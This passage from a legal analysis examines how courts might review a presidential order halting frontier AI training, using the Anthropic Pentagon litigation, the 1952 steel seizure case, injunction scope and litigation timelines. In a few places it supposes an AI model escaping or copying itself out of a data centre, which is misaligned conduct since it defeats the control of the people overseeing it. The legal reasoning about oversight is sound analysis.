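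That last point should be much easier to prove against order A. A president has a plausible claim to authority over which software his own departments use, but almost none over what a private company does with its own computers. Trump's directive was closer to order D. Still, a developer's lawyers should explain in detail why each possible source of power fails, rather than just cite Youngstown.

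On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while it considered the case. On 25 September it upheld the exclusion 2–1, finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for it (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The panel also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims, both of which had succeeded in California. The California and D.C. rulings can both stand for now because they concern different statutes.

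Neither dispute is over. The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California, paused the government's appeal against Lin's March injunction to wait for the result in Washington, and the appeal was still open in October. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its other case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

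### Freezing the order before trial

A developer can't wait for a full trial, so it would ask for a preliminary injunction. It would have to show that it will probably win, that it will otherwise suffer harm that a later judgment cannot repair, and that fairness and the public interest favour blocking the order while the case proceeds. If it needed relief sooner, it could first ask for a temporary restraining order, which normally lasts up to 14 days.

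In the steel case, Justice Black found the harm serious enough for a court to intervene, partly because the losses were hard to measure and the companies might never have recovered them. An AI developer could make the same argument, because the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts stop unlawful conduct but not award damages.

The idle hardware is the easiest loss to price. At $2 per chip-hour, the 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier examples costs $4.8 million a day, or about $100 million over 21 days and $432 million over 90. The true cost of order A would be lower, because the owner could use the chips for smaller runs or for serving customers. The owner would also keep the training already done, since developers save copies of a model as they go, and a run that stops on day 20 can resume from roughly where it left off. Lost time is probably more serious, especially if foreign rivals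 keep training.

A run that stopped on day 20 needs only nine more days to reach 10^26 operations, so if a judge lifts the halt, the developer may finish before an appeals court can rule. Winning the appeal wouldn't undo the training. The government could order the developer to delete the model, but that would be little help if someone had already copied it or if the model had escaped.

A mistaken halt would mainly cause financial loss and delay, while a mistaken injunction against the order could allow the event the president wanted to prevent. This is a strong argument for the government if it has evidence about a particular training run, but if it has only a general fear of AI, the same argument would justify stopping almost anything.

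A judge could take a middle course between enforcing the order and suspending it. In 1952 the Supreme Court left the steel mills under government control while it considered the case, but barred the commerce secretary from changing wages. A judge today could let a developer finish its training run on condition that it not release the model or use it internally until the appeal was over. These conditions would protect against a dangerous product, but not against a model that caused harm during training.

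The Anthropic courts weighed the same harm differently. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the D.C. Circuit's April order weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial interference with military technology during a war. Lin had evidence that the sanctions could cost Anthropic billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, and she saw no specific security risk to weigh against that loss. Order A would hurt a whole industry, so the harm to developers would weigh more than Anthropic's did in the D.C. Circuit, but the danger the president described would presumably be greater too.

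### How far judges defer to an emergency

Judges are reluctant to second-guess a president's assessment of a danger but much less reluctant to decide what a statute means, and that difference often settles the case.

*Trump v. Illinois*, the National Guard case, is a recent example of courts reviewing a president's factual claims. The government argued that protests had left it unable to enforce federal law with its regular forces. The trial judge found the government's account of the protests unreliable. An appeals court deferred heavily to the president's assessment but still found too little evidence for it. The Supreme Court relied mainly on the wording of the Guard statute, so it barely needed to discuss how bad the protests were.

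Order C would probably produce a similar argument. A judge might accept the president's claim of an emergency without much inquiry, then rule against him because no foreign party had an interest in the chips. Order A leaves less room for this approach. It gives the judge no statutory words to interpret, and the emergency is the main reason for letting the president act alone, so the judge would have to look at the facts.

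At the May argument in Anthropic's case in Washington, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box", and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Government lawyers defending a halt would quote these remarks and argue that if even a model's makers can't fully predict it, a court can't call the president's fear unreasonable. The judges, however, were discussing whether the Pentagon could decline to use a model. Unpredictability is a good reason to keep software out of a weapons system, but that doesn't mean the president may forbid a company to create the software.

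Lin was willing to defer as well, but she wanted some reason to believe the threat was real. The government's entire explanation was a four-page memorandum, which officials wrote after two of the three actions it was meant to justify. In it, they warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off in the middle of a military operation. The government later dropped that claim, because Anthropic has no access to its models once the Pentagon has deployed them. The day after the Pentagon finalised the designation, an official told Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the stated reasons were a pretext.

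A president who wants a halt to survive review should collect the evidence before signing the order, have technical staff check it, and make sure officials don't contradict it afterward. If the president has to act overnight, the order should state that, and the agencies should send the court a fuller account within days.

### Whom an injunction protects

Until recently, if one developer won its case, a judge might have blocked the halt for everybody. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), a case about Trump's order denying citizenship to some children born in the United States, the Supreme Court held 6–3 that judges probably lack the power to issue such universal injunctions. An injunction may go only as far as needed to give the plaintiffs complete relief.

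Under that rule, the developer that sued could resume training while its competitors stayed idle. The injunction might also cover its cloud provider, since the developer could not train if it could not rent chips. But the competitors would likely sue too, and there are so few frontier developers that all of them could join one lawsuit within days. *CASA* would therefore probably keep order A in force only slightly longer.

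The ruling left open whether the APA allows a judge to set aside an agency's decision for everyone. Lin used the APA to set aside Hegseth's designation, but that designation named only Anthropic. If Commerce issued a rule to carry out order B, the developers could ask a court to set the rule aside for the whole industry. Order E is the most vulnerable to even a narrow injunction, because China might call the pause broken if a single American company resumed work.

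### The 90-day clock

The steel litigation moved fast. On 9 April 1952, the day after the seizure, a judge refused the companies a restraining order. A different judge, David Pine, ruled for them on 29 April, 21 days after the seizure, and signed the injunction the next day. Within hours, the appeals court suspended it by a 5–4 vote. On 3 May the Supreme Court took the case without waiting for the appeals court to decide it. It heard argument on 12 and 13 May and ruled on 2 June, 55 days after the seizure. Because the injunction was suspended, the companies did not get their mills back until more than a month after Pine signed it.

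| Court action | Days after the government acted | Same point in a halt signed on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois: trial judge blocks the Guard | 5 | 10 December |
| Steel: Pine rules for the companies | 21 | 26 December |
| Anthropic: Lin's preliminary injunction | 27 | 1 January |
| Anthropic: D.C. Circuit refuses to suspend the exclusion | 36 | 10 January |
| Steel: Supreme Court judgment | 55 | 29 January |
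| Illinois: Supreme Court leaves the block in place | 80 | 23 February |
| Anthropic: Lin's final ruling | 181 | After the halt has ended |
| Anthropic: D.C. Circuit's final ruling | 206 | After the halt has ended |

The length of the halt would depend on which of these examples the courts followed. If a trial judge blocks order A in the last week of December and the higher courts leave the injunction in place, the halt lasts about three weeks. If an appeals court suspends the injunction and the Supreme Court takes as long as it did in 1952, the halt runs for 55 of its 90 days, even though the president loses. If the courts deny early relief, as the D.C. Circuit did, the halt runs for all 90 days whether or not the order is lawful.

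The interim rulings may therefore matter more than the final one, and the choice of court could be important. A developer based in San Francisco would surely prefer Lin's court to the D.C. panel that heard Anthropic's other case. If the government lost, it would appeal the same day.

Courts normally dismiss a case once there is nothing left to stop, so the president might hope to avoid a ruling by letting the order expire. But courts make an exception for conduct that is too brief to litigate and likely to recur. A 90-day halt that the president could renew would be a strong candidate for this exception, particularly if he had said he might renew it. A ruling after the 90 days would not restore the lost training time, but it could prevent a second halt.

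### Speech and property claims

A halt order in category one can still violate the Bill of Rights. Lin's ruling suggests that the most dangerous claim against it would be retaliation. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling" while imposing the sanctions, and Lin found that the government was punishing the company for criticising it. If a president halted training only at a developer he had been insulting for months, that developer would have a good First Amendment case even if a statute plainly authorised the order. An order that applied one threshold to every company would be much safer. Developers might also argue that training a model is speech, but no court has settled that question, and a limit on computing operations does not depend on what a model says.

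Due process also favours a general rule. Officials who single out a company usually have to tell it why and let it respond before they act. Lin accepted an exception for urgent cases, such as when a suspected terrorist group might move its money before officials can act. That exception would cover a model about to copy itself out of a data centre, but not a danger that officials had been discussing since the spring.

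Property claims are less likely to stop a halt. The gold mine case is an unfavorable precedent for any developer seeking compensation, and in 2002 the Supreme Court held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A developer with unusually heavy losses might still win compensation in the Court of Federal Claims, but probably years after training had resumed.
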